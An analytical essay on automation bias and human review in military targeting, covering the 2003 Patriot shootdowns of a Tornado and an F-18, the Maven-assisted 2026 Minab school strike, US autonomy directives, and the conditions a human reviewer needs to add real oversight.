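A Patriot battery's radar detects an object, and the battery's computer classifies it. In semi-automatic mode, or management by consent, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, or management by exception, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working on Army air defence. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a high tolerance for mistakes made sense. Patriot covers lower airspace, which friendly aircraft also use, so the Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step.

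After that war, the Army was proud of Patriot and inclined to trust it. It then shortened the training and used less experienced crews. In 1992, Hawley wrote an unpublished paper about the dangers of automating air defence. After the shootings of 2003, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

### One minute over Kuwait

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired, as the rules of engagement allowed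 in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world. A Tornado coming down to land met them. One criterion was the lack of an IFF reply, so the crew's check repeated part of the evidence the computer had already used and couldn't expose the mistake.

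The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

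The crew had completed their training, but it focused on generic threats rather than Iraq's weapons or false alarms. It taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting could kill a crew if the missile was real, so they had little chance to learn from experience that a classification might change.

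Hawley names unwarranted reliance on the system as a major contributor to both shootdowns. The Tornado case is weaker evidence of automation bias because the Patriot crew, like Hale when her camera showed only fog, had hardly any information that contradicted the machine. The Army had also taught the crew to trust the computer, so the organisation was at least as much at fault as anyone's psychology.

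Reported rates of automation bias need similar care. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, write that people in high-stakes work accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong. Mercado's students accepted bad plans more than twice as often when they saw only the plan as when they saw the complete display. The rate depends so much on what else people can see that no single figure will apply to a new system.

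### Launchers at ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before anyone fired. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system stayed in automatic mode but had no launchers ready to fire. Then electromagnetic interference on the radar produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

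According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker looked for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F-18, and the missile destroyed it, killing the pilot. The director either didn't know about the automatic mode or forgot about it in the rush.

The human step that commanders had added made an ordinary order dangerous. A person had formally let the Patriot fire without deciding to shoot at anything. Hale would face the same problem if a button marked "prepare Boat 1" also released the boat to carry out an instruction that somebody had approved an hour earlier.

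An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Why a reliable system was often wrong

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and stopped eight for certain and probably the ninth. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,500 sorties.

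That sounds very reliable, but a crew about to fire needs a different figure, the share of engagements that were mistakes.

2 / (9 + 2) = 18%

Friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even very rare errors made up a large share of the shots. With nine real missiles, keeping errors to 1 percent of shots would have required Patriot to shoot down only one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 sorties. A crew who had watched thousands of aircraft pass safely had much less reason to trust a particular alarm than to trust the system in general.

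The Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The air defence systems did not reliably share information, which could leave a battery largely isolated. The largely automatic way of operating was better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace with many friendly aircraft. The Board recommended more operator oversight and control.

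Hawley is less hopeful about that remedy, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Air defence had long been required to have "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in Hawley's experience developers felt they had met the requirement if there was a "warm body" at the console. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

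After the shootings, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong and taught crews to question its classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training and that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

For the rest of the war, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, but no more came, so the rule was never tested against them. Hawley himself accepts a high degree of automation against a large salvo of missiles, because people approving each shot would be overwhelmed.

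### Maven and the first day of the war on Iran

In the second case, most targets were places that planners could study in advance. US and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With the help of the Maven Smart System, they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

Palantir's Maven software combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders choose targets and direct operations. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) places Maven between the first intelligence and the later reviews. People involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said that staff in earlier conflicts took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

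A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though each target review could take longer because many people worked in parallel and began before the war. But officials told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets.

### The school in Minab

On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times counted more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children, though other reports give different totals.

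The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows painted walls and play markings. An American analyst reportedly noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site went into Maven still classified as a military facility and appeared among the recommended targets for the first day.

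The age of the data is the best-supported part of the explanation, because anyone can compare the images with the classification. The role of AI is much less certain. Unnamed officials involved in the investigation said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it isn't clear why.

Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that no evidence points to a failure of its software. A person familiar with the matter said that the company has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and that the feature has caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore feasible, but it might not have caught this error.

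Palantir wants to keep its product clear of blame, and officials may find it easier to blame software or staff cuts than their own commanders. Press reports that repeat the claim of over-reliance add little evidence. For instance, Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* takes the claim from Bloomberg's report on the same investigation.

The known facts fit several explanations. The software may have ranked the site higher because of the false classification. It may only have produced the list so quickly that people had less opportunity to look at a picture. Staff may have skipped a check because they thought Maven did it. Or the strike might have happened without any AI, since a planner working by hand from the same database would have found the same entry. To choose between them, investigators would need to establish what Maven displayed about the site, who looked at that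 information and for how long.

The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the investigation in March, to be led by a general from outside Central Command, and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months.

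In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The duty to verify targets applies whether a person or a program puts them on the list.

### Whether speed defeats review

Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The argument is that software can propose targets and courses of action far faster than people can check them, so approval becomes a formality.

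If each of 1,000 targets needs 30 minutes of independent checking, the whole list takes 500 hours, which 50 people can do in a ten-hour day. A military that can launch 1,000 strikes can assign 50 people to check them. Reviewers can't keep up when commanders use software to generate many more targets but don't add reviewers.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams map where civilians are and suggest ways to strike that endanger them less. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that Hegseth had cut several of these teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's from ten people to one. If reviewers divided 1,000 targets among themselves over ten hours of work, that cut would reduce the time available for each target from six minutes to 36 seconds.

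According to the officials, nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not mandatory. A review might not have flagged a problem, but six minutes is enough time to open a recent satellite image.

Defenders of AI-supported targeting can reply that people make terrible mistakes without it. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Besides the two Patriot shootings in the 2003 Iraq war, the Defense Science Board counted a third incident, in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. AI-supported targeting should therefore be compared with ordinary targeting, including its mistakes.

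Nobody has published the error rates needed for that comparison, and a lower rate could still mean more mistakes. Suppose planners working by hand approve 100 targets a day and get one in 100 wrong. With software, they approve 1,000 a day and get one in 200 wrong, so their mistakes rise from one a day to five. If the list of targets were fixed, the lower error rate would mean fewer mistakes in total, but the total can rise if speed leads commanders to strike more targets.

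Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, who briefed the Defense Science Board's Patriot inquiry more than twenty years ago, warns in O'Connor's article that such tools may speed up existing errors if people don't properly review the output.

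### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons, the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force (quoted in Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). That phrase doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and it sets no minimum time for judgment.

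The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). Patriot in automatic mode fits that definition. Software that proposes a building for people to approve does not, because people still order the strike. Maven's reported role before Minab would also fall outside the definition, even if the people approving the strike had hardly looked, because the definition depends only on whether there is a human step and not on how good it is.

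A 2026 contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, raised the same problem. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth insisted that it allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would still have allowed software that recommends targets to people.

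A 2021 Pentagon memo does cover decision-support tools. It sets out six tenets of responsible AI, including real-time monitoring, but it is not a formal instruction, and compliance is uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, questioned officials on ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps with education on the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

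In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, but there was no public sign of a new version by early December. Other rules are moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and that a new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true today, but the chapter describes a change from systems that need human approval before they act to systems that act unless a human intervenes, which is the same change that Patriot crews made by turning a switch.

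UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that draft United Nations rules no longer require a person to verify a target selected by AI before a strike, after the two countries had that requirement removed.

### Human control or human command

Many critics of autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues find no agreed definition of the term, but they list four elements that existing definitions share. The operator must have suitable training and clear information. The operator must also be able to intervene, with enough time to understand what is happening. The system's makers must test it thoroughly so that it is predictable and reliable. Somebody must be accountable at every stage, from design to retirement.

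The Tornado case shows why the phrase "meaningful human control" includes the word "meaningful". The Patriot crew formally had control because they could have held their fire. But they had a minute to decide, no training in false alarms, and a computer that misclassified a landing aircraft as a missile.

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command", in which a capable machine acts on its own within the commander's intent, as a subordinate officer would. They think control is the wrong aim for such machines because constant supervision removes the speed that makes them useful and fails when an enemy jams the radio link. Devitt, from whom they take the term, suggested that commanders set limits in advance, much as patients do in directives about future medical care.

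This describes how Hale's captain treats Hale, and it would suit an agent looking after two patrol boats. But a good subordinate also notices when an order no longer fits the situation. An officer told to destroy a naval building, for example, might stop on seeing a football pitch and painted walls. Software will do this only if somebody has given it the picture and set it up to check. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a foundation of this style of command among people, probably can't extend to a machine.

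The Patriot battery near Kuwait already worked in much this way. Its superiors had set the limits in advance, including permission to fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, and the crew stayed within them. The limits defined what the crew could shoot at but relied on the computer to classify it correctly. Limits for an agent should also cover the quality of the evidence. Hale's captain might let the agent block any boat that two different kinds of sensor identify as a threat. A targeting staff might rule out striking any building that nobody has checked on a recent image.

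Human command in this sense lets commanders make the judgment earlier, in calmer conditions, which is an advantage if they use the time to think about how the classifier might be wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

A person who approves a machine's recommendation can add something only under certain conditions, and an organisation can test for each of them.

| What the reviewer needs | What it means in practice | How to test for it |
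|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to understand the recommendation and then look for a reason to reject it | Count approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the file |
| Independent evidence | A source that the recommendation did not use | Ask what she would see if the recommendation were wrong |
| The age of the data | The date of the newest picture and of the last human check | Plant some outdated entries and count how many she questions |
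| Authority to refuse | Her refusal stands unless somebody answers her doubt | Count refusals, and find out what happened to the people who made them |

It is easy to overestimate how much independent evidence reviewers have. Suppose 5 percent of the targets on a list are wrong, and a reviewer with her own source catches 80 percent of those errors, leaving 1 percent of the original list wrong. A second reviewer who uses another independent source and catches 80 percent of the remaining errors would reduce that to 0.2 percent. But if three reviewers all consult the database that produced the list, they may catch none of the errors. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally all helped assess targets for US strikes, but their approvals are a weak safeguard if they all rely on the same database entry.

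A date on the screen may not be enough either. In the convoy experiments, people who saw the age of a report without its implications made worse decisions. A reviewer could mistake "Classified as military in 2015" for a well-established fact, but could act on a note such as "New walls and a separate entrance since the last check."

How much authority a system should have to fire without human approval depends on the harm a wrong refusal could do. If a Patriot crew wrongly refuse to fire at a real missile, they may be dead a minute later, so there is a case for letting the system fire unless they stop it. A building will still be there the next day, and although planners who want to paralyse an enemy on the first day lose something by waiting, they lose very little by leaving one doubtful building off a list of a thousand. A strike on such a target should not go ahead if the reviewer is unsure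 or hasn't answered.
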